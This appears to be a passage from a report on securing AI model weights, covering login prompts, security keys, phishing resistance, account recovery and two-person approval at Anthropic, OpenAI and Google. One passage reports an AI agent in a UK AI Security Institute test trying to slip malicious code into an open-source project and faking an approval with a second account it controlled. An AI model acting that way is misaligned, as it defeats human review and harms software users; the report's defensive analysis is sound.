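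Attackers exploit users' habit of approving login prompts. In prompt bombing, an attacker who already has the password triggers one prompt after another until the user approves one. Cisco spotted about 15,000 such attempts between 2023 and 2024, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024). A security key that the user has to touch at the computer is much harder to abuse remotely in this way.

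### Prompts triggered by risk signals

A service can also show a prompt only when something looks unusual, such as a new device or an unfamiliar network. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested this on a year of logins at the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor, covering 3.3 million users and 31.3 million attempts. They calculated a risk score for each login from the network address and the description that a browser sends of itself:

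S = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | user)] × [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | user)] × … × [p(user | attack) / p(user | genuine)]

Each x is one feature of the login. Its factor is the feature's frequency among all logins divided by its frequency in this user's history. If 20% of all logins come from a certain browser and the engineer uses it 80% of the time, the factor is 0.25 and the score falls. If the engineer uses it 2% of the time, the factor is 10. The last factor compares the user's share of expected attacks with their share of genuine logins. When the score passes a threshold, the service requires more proof.

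A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also prompts genuine users more often. Wiefling and colleagues simulated attackers who had the password and imitated the victim's location, device and browser. Flagging 99.5% of them meant prompting a typical genuine user who had logged in twelve times about once every 2.4 logins. Prompts fell to about every fourth login at 99%, every sixth at 98% and every twelfth at 90%. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier test on a small website, found that most genuine users were never prompted at settings that caught somewhat under 98% of such attackers.

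The Telenor data also included 87 real account takeovers that the company's security team had discovered. A setting that prompted genuine users every sixth login flagged 68 of the takeovers and missed 19, or 22%. Catching four more would have required prompting genuine users more often than every second login. The true miss rate could be higher, because the data leaves out takeovers that the security team never discovered.

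People who rarely log in get more prompts. At a setting that flagged 99% of the imitating attackers, daily users saw a prompt at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less saw one almost every time. Infrequent users' devices and addresses change more between logins, and the formula's last factor also raises their scores. This suits weight exports fairly well, since an engineer who exports a checkpoint once a month can tolerate a prompt each time.

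These error rates may not apply to an AI developer. Company laptops and office networks vary less than customers' phones, which should reduce needless prompts. But 97% of the attacks identified at Telenor came from a different country than the victim, and a capable intruder would log in from the same country. Malicious software on the engineer's own laptop would match the engineer's usual device and network address, and probably their working hours.

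Google is extending risk checks from logins to individual actions. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes an administrator who looks up facts about a system that any experienced colleague would know, then starts a rapid series of risky operations. The security system stops the operations and demands a touch of the security key. Other signals can lead it to request a written reason, a manager's approval or a selfie. Valente and Zalewski also expect the security system to drop some prompts when a person's behaviour looks normal. They give no error rates, so it is unclear how often the system would stop honest administrators or miss dishonest ones.

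For weight exports, risk signals should add prompts but never remove the fixed one, because the most dangerous intruder is the one who looks normal. NIST similarly allows signs of possible fraud to prompt extra controls, but not to replace a login factor or change a login's strength level. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) proposes also restricting what a user can do after a doubtful login, based on the remaining risk and how critical each operation is. A user with a slightly suspicious login might still be able to query a model but not export it.

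### A recent login doesn't show intent

The engineer's new token records who logged in, when and how, but not whether the engineer understood the request or wanted this particular checkpoint copied. If malicious software requests a different checkpoint just before the engineer requests the right one, the engineer sees the expected login page and touches the key, and the resulting token looks the same as if the login had been for the right checkpoint.

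At AAL3, NIST requires each login to demonstrate "authentication intent", which means that the person meant to log in but doesn't cover what they meant to do next. The login page could help by showing the checkpoint's name and destination, but Bertocci and Campbell's standard defines no field for those details. The service's refusal describes the login it needs and, if necessary, a missing permission. Valente and Zalewski make confirming intent a separate step. In their example, an AI agent tries to open a confidential planning document. The person behind the agent must confirm that they wanted this, and then the team that owns the document must approve.

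## Login proofs that resist phishing

When the engineer touched the security key at three o'clock, the login server recorded a "hardware-key" login. That record is useful only if nobody else could have produced the login, including someone who had lured the engineer to a fake login page. The key protects against this by producing an assertion, a signed message proving that the key's holder answered a particular challenge.

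The format comes from W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, which governs what a website and a browser send each other. W3C, the web's main standards body, completed the third version in August. A companion specification from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, governs what the browser and a separate security key send each other. Together the two specifications are known as FIDO2.

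### How an assertion works

When the engineer first registered the security key, it generated two linked numbers for the company's login site. The private key makes signatures and stays inside the device. The login server keeps the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Each later login has five steps:

1. The login server sends the browser a random challenge. W3C's sample code uses 32 bytes, and NIST requires at least eight.
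2. The browser writes the challenge and the real address of the page into a short record. It passes a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of that record to the security key, along with the site's name.
3. The security key looks for a private key registered under that name and waits for a touch. It may also require a PIN or fingerprint, which it checks itself.
4. The security key signs the hash together with some data of its own, including a hash of the site's name and flags that record the touch and the PIN.
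5. The login server finds the matching public key and checks the signature. It also confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the address is its own, and that the flags show what it requires.

The browser's record might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "webauthn.get",
  "challenge": "q8Zt0m3WcR1vX6yLh2NsPf7uKdJ4aGe9TbQi5oVxYkE",
  "origin": "https://login.example.com"
}
```

And the signature is:

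signature = sign(private key, security key's data + SHA-256(browser's record))

Changing one letter of the address changes the SHA-256 hash, so the signature no longer matches. A recorded assertion will not work the next day because the server will have sent a different challenge.

The PIN protects against someone who steals the device. NIST allows at most ten wrong attempts in a row, so a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN. But the server has to check the PIN flag, because an assertion without it proves only that someone touched the device.

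### Why a fake site can relay a code but not an assertion

Suppose the engineer follows a link to login.example.net, a copy of the company's real page at login.example.com, and types in a password and a six-digit code from a phone app. The intruder's software enters both at the real site while the code is still valid. Both are correct, and neither shows the server who typed it. This is why NIST doesn't consider any method phishing-resistant if it relies on typing in a code.

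With a security key, the intruder's software can still fetch a challenge from the real site and pass it to the engineer's browser. But the browser is on example.net, so it asks the security key for a login to example.net, which the key doesn't have. Even if the engineer had once registered the device there, the assertion would contain the wrong address and a signature from a private key that the real server doesn't recognise. The engineer doesn't need to notice the odd address, and NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires that it not depend on the user's vigilance.

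The protection depends on the browser correctly identifying the site by its certificate. An attacker who fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real address and could redirect the engineer's traffic might pass as the real site. US government smart cards avoid this problem because each signature works only on the encrypted connection it was made for. NIST considers that method more secure but accepts both as phishing-resistant.

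### Hardware-bound keys and synchronised passkeys

A passkey is a WebAuthn credential that can replace a password. Some passkeys never leave one device, such as a security key or a protected chip in a laptop. Others synchronise through a cloud account, so a passkey created on a phone also works on the owner's tablet.

| | Hardware-bound key | Synchronised passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Stays in one device | Copied to the cloud and other devices |
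| Fake login site | Fails | Fails |
| Lost device | The owner needs a spare key or account recovery | The owner signs in to the cloud account on a new device |
| Takeover of the cloud account | No effect | May give the intruder the passkey |
| NIST's top level (AAL3) | Accepted, with a PIN, fingerprint or password | Not accepted |
| NIST's middle level (AAL2) | Accepted, with a second factor | Accepted, with a second factor |

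AAL3 requires a private key that nobody can copy off its device, which excludes synchronised passkeys. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* describes three ways to lose control of a synchronised passkey: an intruder breaks into the cloud service, an intruder gets through the cloud account's recovery process, or the owner shares the passkey. The remedies it lists include encrypting the passkey with a secret that the cloud provider doesn't know, requiring a two-factor login before a new device can join, and managing company devices so that staff can't share passkeys.

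For ordinary work, a synchronised passkey is a big improvement on a password and a code. It is a poor choice for weight exports, because an engineer's personal cloud account could become part of the company's defences. The login server can check a flag in the assertion that shows whether the passkey can synchronise. The flag is only as trustworthy as the device that sets it, so a company should also require attestation, a signed statement of the device's make and properties, at registration. NIST recommends attestation for federal agencies' own systems.

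### What the attack studies measured

In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues examined how often extra login checks, or challenges, stopped hijackers of Google accounts. They matched login records from February to May 2018 with lists of known attacks, which gave them 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had targeted particular people. The table shows the share of challenges that attackers did not pass, with error margins in percentage points.

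| Check | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code from an app | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | 2 of 2 |

The security key's perfect record is based on very few attempts. A method that stopped only half of targeted attacks would still stop two in a row a quarter of the time.

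The other percentages overstate how well the weaker methods work, because an attacker who skipped a challenge to try a different one counted as stopped. Targeted attackers skipped 43% of phone prompts and 12% of text-message challenges. Of the challenges they didn't skip, they passed about 18% of the prompts and 27% of the text messages. They also tried repeatedly, with 453 challenges across 214 accounts, or about two each, and some successful attacks took as many as nine challenges. An attacker who passes 24% of text-message challenges would get in 42% of the time with two independent tries.

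In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied workplace accounts at Microsoft, using suspicious activity from April to September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of the flagged accounts and confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA) and 15,195 of accounts without it. Because reviews catch only a small share of takeovers, Meyer and colleagues estimated that share from random samples of all accounts and divided the confirmed counts by it. For accounts with MFA, the share was between 2.2% and 3.0%, which gave a total of about 59,000 takeovers. The estimated risk of takeover was 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without it, a reduction of 99.22%.

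Companies chose whether to turn on multi-factor authentication, so some of that difference may exist because the companies that did were more careful in other ways. A second sample partly avoids this problem because it covered only accounts that had multi-factor authentication and whose leaked passwords attackers had demonstrably tried. The extra check failed for 1.44% of these 7,861 accounts, or roughly 113. Text messages failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's phone app just under 1%. Meyer and colleagues give no separate figure for security keys.

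An AI developer can learn little from these samples about the well-funded attackers described in the draft standard for security level 5. The bots show what cheap automation can do, and many of the phishers moved on when they met an obstacle. The Google sample of targeted attacks comes closest, but it includes only hijackings that Google discovered. It covers 214 accounts, many of them hijacked through phishing emails written for the victim. The Microsoft figures mix attackers of every skill level. A well-funded group would probably attack the engineer's laptop or look for another way into the account. The argument for using security keys against such a group is based on how the signature works, and it applies only to fake login pages.

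### When people fall back to a weaker method

If the login server offers a text message to anyone who can't find their security key, an intruder can choose the text message too. Google (2019) reported that when an account had no recovery phone number, Google might fall back on questions such as where the owner last signed in. Protection against phishing could then drop to 10%, because a fake page can ask the same question.

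Removing the fallback locks people out. In one Google experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when they faced a login challenge. Doerfler and colleagues also studied 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users. In part of that study, they gave randomly chosen challenges to people logging in from familiar devices or networks.

| Check | Phishing challenges not passed | Legitimate users who passed |
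|---|---|---|
| Prompt on a phone | 99% | 35% |
| Code by text message | 96% | 45% |
| Code to a backup email address | 92% | 22% |
| Giving a known phone number | 26% | 64% |
| Naming the last login location | 10% | 62% |

Phishers most often passed the checks that users found easiest. The pass rates are lower than they would be in practice, because a "skip" button appeared after five seconds and users could continue even with a wrong answer. Over 97% of users got into their accounts within a short time.

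People who had already turned on two-factor login did better, passing 67% of security-key challenges. Almost everyone who tried succeeded, so in nearly all the other cases the user had given up or switched to another method. Printed backup codes were a poor substitute, with a pass rate of 48%. These users were members of the public, and engineers who use a security key every day would probably do better.

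Google responded by selecting the strongest check that the account owner should be able to pass, and never offering a weaker class of check after a failure. An AI developer can be stricter because it can issue equipment to its staff. If every engineer who exports weights has a second registered security key, the login server doesn't need to accept anything weaker for exports.

To counter prompt bombing, some systems require the user to copy a number from the login page into the phone app, which prevents absent-minded approval. But a fake login page can display the same number, so a security key is still better for sensitive operations.

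### Resets and newly added keys

An intruder who can't use the engineer's security key may try to register another one. The new key would keep working after the engineer changed the password, and its assertions would be valid. A hijacked session should therefore not be enough to add a device. Before a device is added, NIST requires a login at the strength the new device will have, or at the strongest level the account already supports if that is lower. It also requires a notice to the owner through a separate channel.

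This leaves a gap if the export service doesn't check login strength. Someone who has passed only a middle-level login can add another middle-level device, and a service that accepts any recent login would accept a login made with that device. The checkpoint service in the earlier example avoids this by requiring a "hardware-key" login.

A caller may also persuade the help desk that they are the engineer and have lost their security key. Strict login rules don't help if the reset process is lax, and NIST's rules are looser for account recovery than for login. Most accounts that can log in at NIST's top level have the same recovery requirements as accounts at the middle level. Two recovery codes obtained in different ways are enough, such as one saved on paper and one sent by email. Only accounts whose owners originally proved their identity in person, at NIST's highest level of identity checking,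 need a comparison with a stored fingerprint or face.

A company can better protect the accounts of the few people who handle weights by requiring them to collect a new security key in person from someone who checks their identity, and by blocking exports from the account for a day or two afterwards. The delay gives the real owner time to react to the notice about the new key. It would frustrate an engineer with an urgent job, but a colleague can request the export instead.

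### Physical keys at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic requires physical security keys for access to model weights, as part of a longer approval process. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a brand of security key, to protect its employees and infrastructure.

OpenAI has also extended the requirement to some people outside the company. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers models that are more capable in cybersecurity and refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, announced that individual members using the most capable of these models would have to turn on a stricter account setting from 1 June. The setting disables passwords, shortens sessions and alerts users to new logins. It also replaces recovery by email and text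 message with backup passkeys, security keys and recovery keys. OpenAI's support staff can't restore access for these users, so an attacker can't trick them into resetting an account, but a user who loses their recovery methods could be locked out permanently.

At first, members could use software passkeys, including synchronised ones. From 1 September, OpenAI required individual members to have a hardware-backed passkey and returned those without one to the default models, Mitchell reports. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that any compatible security key is acceptable. It also distinguishes this rule from the programme's identity check, which includes a government ID and links a real person to the account once. The passkey protects the account at each login.

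Hardware-backed passkeys should make stolen accounts much harder to use, and accounts harder to sell, since the seller has to hand over a physical object. They don't stop a vetted member from misusing the models. Under the April terms, organisations could attest that their own login system was phishing-resistant instead of requiring these passkeys. A synchronised passkey can meet that description, so an organisation's members may have weaker protection than individuals.

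The programme controls who can use a model, and no weights leave OpenAI. It is still a useful precedent for weight exports because it holds login and account recovery to the same strict standard.

### The signature does not cover the operation

An assertion proves that someone with the security key responded to a challenge from the real login site. The signed data doesn't include a checkpoint or destination, so malicious software on the laptop can still swap requests as described earlier, for instance by displaying checkpoint 41 and requesting checkpoint 52. Requiring a touch on the key limits the intruder somewhat, because the software can't produce new assertions while the engineer is away.

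A company can include the operation in the signature without any new standard. Instead of sending a purely random challenge, the server can calculate one from the request it has received:

challenge = SHA-256(random number + "copy checkpoint 52 to test cluster")

The resulting assertion is valid only for that request, and the company can later prove which request the security key signed. But the engineer reads the request on the laptop's screen, which shows checkpoint 41. A typical security key has no screen, so the engineer can't see that the signature is for checkpoint 52.

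WebAuthn's first version, from 2019, could optionally show a short transaction text on the authenticator (the security key or phone that signs) and include it in the signature. Browsers didn't adopt this feature, and the next version dropped it. The current standard lists no extensions that the authenticator itself processes. A separate W3C specification for online payments, Secure Payment Confirmation, makes the browser display the payee and the amount and add them to the signed record. It doesn't cover operations such as weight exports, and it displays the details on the same computer that the intruder may control.

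The standards blog self-issued describes a proposed "raw signing" extension that would let an authenticator sign any data with a separate private key. A digital identity wallet already uses the extension, but it is not part of the completed standard. An authenticator could use it to sign the full text of an export request, though the engineer would still need a trustworthy screen to read the request on.

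A phone could provide that screen. In W3C's walkthrough of a login, the phone serving as the authenticator shows the account and some information about the site, but not the operation. A company could build its own approval app that receives the checkpoint's name directly from the storage service, displays it, and signs it after the engineer agrees. An intruder would then need to control both the phone and the laptop to hide the switch. A colleague who reviews the request on another computer can also catch the switch, as long as the details come from the storage service and not from the engineer's laptop.

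## Temporary access approved by a second person

After the engineer touches the security key, the request to copy a checkpoint goes to a colleague. If the colleague agrees, the system creates a grant, which gives one person one permission for a limited time.

### The life of a grant

The company first decides who may request access. *How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes replacing permanent membership of production roles with "eligible membership". A member of a production role can read, change or delete a service's data and run code with the service's authority. An eligible engineer gets these powers only after another authorised person approves a request, and usually keeps them for less than a day. The company needs to regularly remove people who no longer need access from the eligible list, because an engineer who changed teams a year ago could otherwise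 still file a plausible request.

The engineer's request names the checkpoint, the destination, the ticket and the time needed. The system then finds an approver, preferably by a rule that the requester can't influence. After the approval, the record might look like this:

```
{
  "requester": "engineer-17",
  "action": "copy checkpoint 41 to test cluster",
  "reason": "ticket 8841",
  "approver": "engineer-32",
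  "starts": "2026-12-02T15:10:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-02T16:10:00Z"
}
```

*Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025), a paper on access for automated software pipelines, includes a similar sample of a signed approval, with an approver, a reason and an expiry just under six hours after issue. The sample has no fields for the requester or the resource, so other parts of the system have to supply them. An approval record for model weights should contain both, because otherwise someone might use an approval for one checkpoint to copy another.

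The start time of a temporary grant affects how much time people request. If a one-hour grant starts when a colleague clicks "approve" and the engineer is in a meeting, it may expire unused, and next time the engineer will ask for a whole day. It is better to start the hour at first use and cancel the grant if nobody uses it that day.

Easy renewal can turn temporary access back into standing privilege. An engineer who can extend a two-hour grant with one click needs 84 clicks to keep access for a week, and a script can automate them. An extension should therefore need the same approval as a new request.

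After the grant expires, a reviewer compares what the engineer did with what the colleague approved. The reviewer may also find that the job shouldn't have needed a grant. Google audits access requests partly to learn which tools to improve, so that staff won't need the same access again.

### Anthropic's two-party control

In July 2023, Anthropic proposed two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to the environments that production depends on. Employees would instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even young AI companies without large resources could do this.

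The system Anthropic described two years later, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), has the narrower stated purpose of protecting model weights. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization. The authorization must come at the time of the request, which rules out blanket approvals given weeks earlier, and the permission times out automatically. Anthropic also expected the system to help its security monitoring, because there would be fewer open permissions to watch.

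Anthropic still needed to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls, though it didn't say whether any affected two-party control. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic extended the description to "other sensitive resources" and added that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. For public safety, it removed some of the text about two-party control. Two-party approval was still among ten listed controls in August 2026, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six.

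Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026 and reduced the number of human and software accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. Some accounts therefore still had standing access almost three years after the original proposal. Anthropic doesn't say how many, and an account on a system that contains weights can't necessarily read them.

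### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends each request to approvers chosen by a policy. The policy can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to research storage that contains model weights requires multi-party approval. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless someone renews them.

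Access is often too broad because people don't know which narrow role they need, so AccessManager also suggests roles. When an employee searches for a resource, a language model (GPT-4 in 2024) suggests roles that give access to it. The model could suggest the wrong role, so the employee checks the suggestion before requesting it, as do any approvers the policy requires. OpenAI didn't publish how often the suggestions were wrong or whether people's permissions became narrower. An approver who doesn't know the roles well may trust a suggestion because it came from the company's own tool.

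OpenAI's May 2026 framework still gives multi-party approval as an example of how it protects unreleased weights. In the same list, OpenAI says it regularly reviews the access controls on interfaces to model parameters and "may" monitor and log how people get access. The list doesn't mention AccessManager or expiring grants, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 design is still in use.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
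|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a second person | Access to weights and other sensitive resources | Access to storage with weights, and other roles if the policy requires it | Temporary membership of production roles, and risky commands |
| Reason | Required | Not mentioned | Required; for sufficiently sensitive services, an ongoing emergency |
| Approver | A second employee | People set by policy | Another authorised person |
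| Length of a grant | Limited, not published | Limited, not published | Typically under a day |
| Review of past grants | Not described | Not described | Every grant for the most critical services |

Google does more than the other two to try to make grants unnecessary. Most of its staff can reach production only through "safe proxies", tools that run a fixed set of commands on a person's behalf. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, can run without approval, but deleting data requires a second person's approval. Google reports that these proxies have largely eliminated the need for temporary role membership. An AI developer could do the same for evaluations with a tool that runs a test on a checkpoint and returns the scores, so that the testing team never needs a copy of the checkpoint.

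### How much exposure does expiry remove?

Suppose 60 accounts at an AI company have permanent permission to read model weights. Over a 168-hour week, that is 60 × 168 = 10,080 account-hours of exposure. If the company switches to 25 two-hour grants a week, exposure falls to 25 × 2 = 50 account-hours, a reduction of 99.5%.

The sum measures how long an intruder could read the weights by controlling an account, without requesting access. An intruder who breaks into a random account at a random moment and has to act immediately would find the permission active about once in 200 attempts.

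A capable intruder can wait for a compromised account to receive access. If the 25 grants a week fall at random among the 60 accounts, a particular account has a 34% chance of receiving at least one in a week, or 1 − (59/60)²⁵, and an 81% chance over four weeks. The 99.5% reduction in exposure therefore lowers the chance of success by only about a fifth for someone who can stay hidden on an engineer's laptop for a month. However, the intruder must stay hidden for longer, which gives the security team more time to notice.

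The sum also leaves out software accounts. Ten service accounts with permanent access for backups and training jobs would add 1,680 account-hours a week, over 30 times the total from the engineers' grants. A company that reports only the figure for people could look almost fully protected while most of its exposure remains.

Account-hours also don't measure potential damage. An hour of access to one checkpoint counts the same as an hour of access to every model the company has. Shortening each grant from two hours to one would halve the total but still leave a thief plenty of time to copy a model. The figure is useful for tracking whether standing access is shrinking, but not for estimating the chance of theft.

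### What a second account adds

The second person is supposed to stop an intruder who requests access from the engineer's account, but the protection depends heavily on how many people can approve.

This example again assumes that each account has a 2% chance of being taken over by an intruder in a given year, and that break-ins are independent. If only one named colleague can approve the engineer's requests, the intruder needs both accounts, and the chance of getting both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. If any one of 30 people can approve, the chance that the intruder controls at least one of their accounts is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Multiplying this by the 2% for the engineer's account gives about 0.9%. Without any approval the chance would be 2%, so requiring approval from any one of 30 people cuts it by only a little more than half.

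An intruder usually doesn't care which engineer's account to use, so the last column covers all 60 accounts that can request weights.

*Own calculation with illustrative figures. The approvers are separate from the 60 requesters.*

| Who can approve | Chance with one particular requester's account | Chance with any of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 2% | 70% |
| Any one of 30 people | 0.91% | 32% |
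| Any two of 30 people | 0.24% | 8.5% |
| Any one of 5 people | 0.19% | 6.7% |
| One named person | 0.04% | 1.4% |

The percentages are high because 2% a year is a pessimistic guess for well-protected accounts. The guess also affects which rule is better. At 2%, requiring two approvals from a pool of 30 protects about as well as requiring one from a pool of five. At 0.1%, it protects about twelve times better, because two break-ins among the approvers become very unlikely. A second approval therefore helps a company with strong security keys and well-managed laptops more than one where intruders often take over accounts.

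These calculations also assume that break-ins are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder takes over the login system and can pose as anyone. With one named approver, the chance for a particular requester's account rises from 0.04% to 1% + 99% × 0.04%, or 1.04%. With 30 possible approvers, it rises from 0.91% to 1.90%, which is less than twice the risk with one named approver, down from about 23 times. Once the login system accounts for most of the risk, the company should focus on securing it, because any additional approvers would log in through it too.

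Identical workstations are another shared weakness. Barrett and colleagues considered giving staff a second, more trusted workstation for production work, but found that people want the same features on both and that the extra equipment is expensive to maintain. They suggest a hardened phone for very risky operations. A separate service shows the request on the phone, and the production system waits for that service's signed confirmation that the requester agreed. The phone protects against widespread compromise of workstations but not, by itself, against a dishonest employee. Adding a colleague's approval on an ordinary web page covers most of both threats with fairly little extra work.

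An approval from a second account also doesn't always come from a second person. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to fake an approval, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anyone can open two accounts on the public internet, but a company can make faking an approval much harder by issuing one account per employee and not letting service or test accounts approve anything.

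### How carefully do colleagues check?

An honest approver who clicks "approve" without reading the request lets it through just as an intruder with a stolen account would. The discussion so far has left out this risk by treating the approver's account as safe whenever no intruder controls it. If the requester is a dishonest employee, the second person protects the system only by reading the request carefully.

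Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually has to show the user any command that isn't on their approved list before running it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that when its own staff reviewed these commands, the review appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thought the likely reason was that reviews almost never turn up anything malicious, so people stop being cautious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. The staff were checking an AI agent's work many times a day, so the finding may apply less to approvers who rarely see a weight request.

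A warning doesn't always make people more careful. While preparing training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An approval system could similarly require a written explanation from anyone who approves a request that the software has marked as unusual.

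Approvers also depend on the information in the request. "Need access for debugging" could describe an honest job or a theft. A ticket number is more specific, but Barrett and colleagues warn that a random number can pass a check that looks only at the format. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google requires the reason to refer to an ongoing production emergency. A dishonest engineer could open a ticket and cite it, so for weight exports the ticket should come from the team that will receive the checkpoint.

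An approver who knows the work can tell whether the reason for a request makes sense. Barrett and colleagues make this point about people who audit past access. A teammate may notice that a coworker keeps opening a resource the job doesn't need, while a central security team can connect small oddities across several teams. Among approvers, a teammate has the context but may also be the requester's friend, while a security engineer is more detached but may not know why anyone would need checkpoint 41.

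Approvals can become favours between friends. Two engineers who often need access soon learn that approving each other's requests quickly gets their own approved quickly. Neither means any harm, but either could exploit the other's quick approvals. A reviewer can find this pattern in the logs. If 60 engineers share 25 grants a week, each receives about 22 a year, so it is easy to notice when one colleague approved 18 of them. On a small team there may be an innocent explanation, so the reviewer should look at the requests before drawing conclusions.

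### Choosing approvers and checking their decisions

If the system picks the approver at random for each request, a requester can't count on a friend to approve it. Random selection also lowers the risk from stolen accounts. Each person in the pool of 30 has a 2% chance of being under the intruder's control, so the chance that the intruder controls both the requester's account and the chosen approver's is 0.04% for a single request, the same as with one named approver. Whenever the system picks an approver the intruder doesn't control, an honest colleague sees the false request.

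Choosing approvers at random works only if the requester can't keep trying. Someone with one accomplice among 30 approvers has a 3% chance of drawing the accomplice on a single request, but a 49% chance over 20 requests. Retrying also helps a dishonest employee who has no accomplice. If each approver catches half of all false requests, trying a second approver raises the employee's chance of success from 50% to 75%. The system should therefore send a cancelled or refused request back to the same approver, or show the next approver what happened.

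A weekly rota, in which one person handles all of a week's requests, is easier to run than a random draw and ensures that someone is expecting them. It is weaker against collusion, because an employee can wait until an accomplice is on duty.

Named custodians, such as the specially screened ones in the draft SL5 standard, are likely to know the weights and what a normal request looks like. They may also find it easier to refuse, since refusing is part of their job and the requester may not be their manager. Five custodians sharing 25 requests a week would review five each, compared with fewer than one each in a pool of 30, but five is still few enough to read properly. The greater danger is that one dishonest custodian can approve a fifth of all requests, or any request if the requester can choose the approver. For weight exports, a reasonable compromise is to require approval from one custodian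 and one of the requester's teammates. This combines the custodian's knowledge with the teammate's, and a dishonest employee would need two accomplices.

Whichever rule a company chooses, approvers must expect that someone may check their decisions. If reviewers examine a random 10% of past grants and recognise every false one, they have a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten false grants. If there is only one false grant, the chance falls to 10%, and one is enough for a thief who wants model weights. Sampling therefore suits frequent operations that do limited harm each time, such as reading private records. Reviewers should examine every grant of access to weights. At ten minutes each, reviewing 25 grants a week would take a little over four hours. Google's security team audits each grant for the most critical services, which is practical because there are few.

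Even a complete review happens after the copying, so it can deter an employee who wants to keep the job but not one who has already arranged to leave the country.

### Break-glass access in emergencies

If the approval service is down, nobody can approve the access needed to repair it. Break-glass access deals with this by letting someone skip the normal checks, with a review afterwards. Barrett and colleagues trace the name to fire alarms that tell people to break the glass in an emergency.

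An emergency route is also an obvious target for an intruder, so Google tightly restricts its own. For its most critical services, even emergency access needs another person's approval. The one exception is a lockout, when staff can't get in by any other means. Google generates the keys for lockouts through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline in tamper-resistant hardware. When someone uses one, the system records the entire session.

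Barrett and colleagues recommend reviewing emergency access within the team, for example at a weekly meeting, so that team members see who used it and whether a normal tool would have worked. Without this peer pressure, emergency access can become routine and the reviews a formality. If one task keeps requiring emergency access, the company needs a safer tool for that task.

Reviewing break-glass access at a weekly meeting is soon enough if an engineer restarted a server without permission, but too late if someone stole weights. An AI developer should therefore limit break-glass access to actions that restore service or reduce harm, such as shutting down a model, returning to an earlier version or tightening a filter. None of these requires a person to receive a copy of the weights. It is hard to imagine an export so urgent that it can't wait an hour for a second person's approval, and an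 intruder could fake such an emergency to avoid needing approval.

Neither AI company has published comparable detail about how its emergency route works. OpenAI considers exceptions with compensating controls vital in some cases, because research infrastructure changes quickly, but it doesn't describe the exceptions. The exceptions Anthropic was reducing in 2025 may have included emergency routes, or they may have been just old systems that didn't yet meet the new rules.

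### What the waiting costs

Barrett and colleagues warn that approval steps can reduce productivity, particularly when people have to wait, but they give no figures. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the 25 weekly requests takes the approver two minutes and leaves the engineer waiting for twenty. Approvers would then spend 50 minutes a week on requests, and engineers would wait a little over eight hours. Much of that wait may not be lost, since the engineers can do other work. This is a small amount of time for a company with 60 people who handle weights.

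An average doesn't show how often requests get stuck. If each approver can respond promptly half the time, a request to one named person gets stuck half the time, a request to a pool of five custodians about 3% of the time, and a request to a pool of 30 almost never. The largest pool therefore gives the fastest answers but the least protection against stolen accounts. These figures assume that each approver's availability is independent of the others', but at three in the morning all five custodians may be asleep.

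Planning avoids some of these delays. Barrett and colleagues suggest tying temporary access to scheduled duty, so that an on-call engineer has the necessary permissions only for that shift. This is sensible for restarting services, but if the permissions covered model weights, the engineer would have hours of unneeded access. If weights need to be copied overnight, the engineer can submit the request that afternoon, and the custodian can approve that one copy before going home.

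## Credentials that expire quickly

Once the colleague approves the copy of checkpoint 41, the engineer has a grant, which is only a record in a database. The storage service needs proof of the grant that it can check on every request, so a program called an issuer creates either an access token or a certificate (a signed statement that links a name to a public key).

### From grant to credential

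1. The copying tool contacts the issuer and presents the engineer's recent login.
2. The issuer checks the login and looks up the grant. It refuses if the grant has expired or covers a different checkpoint.
3. The issuer writes a record of who may do what and until when, and signs it with a private key.
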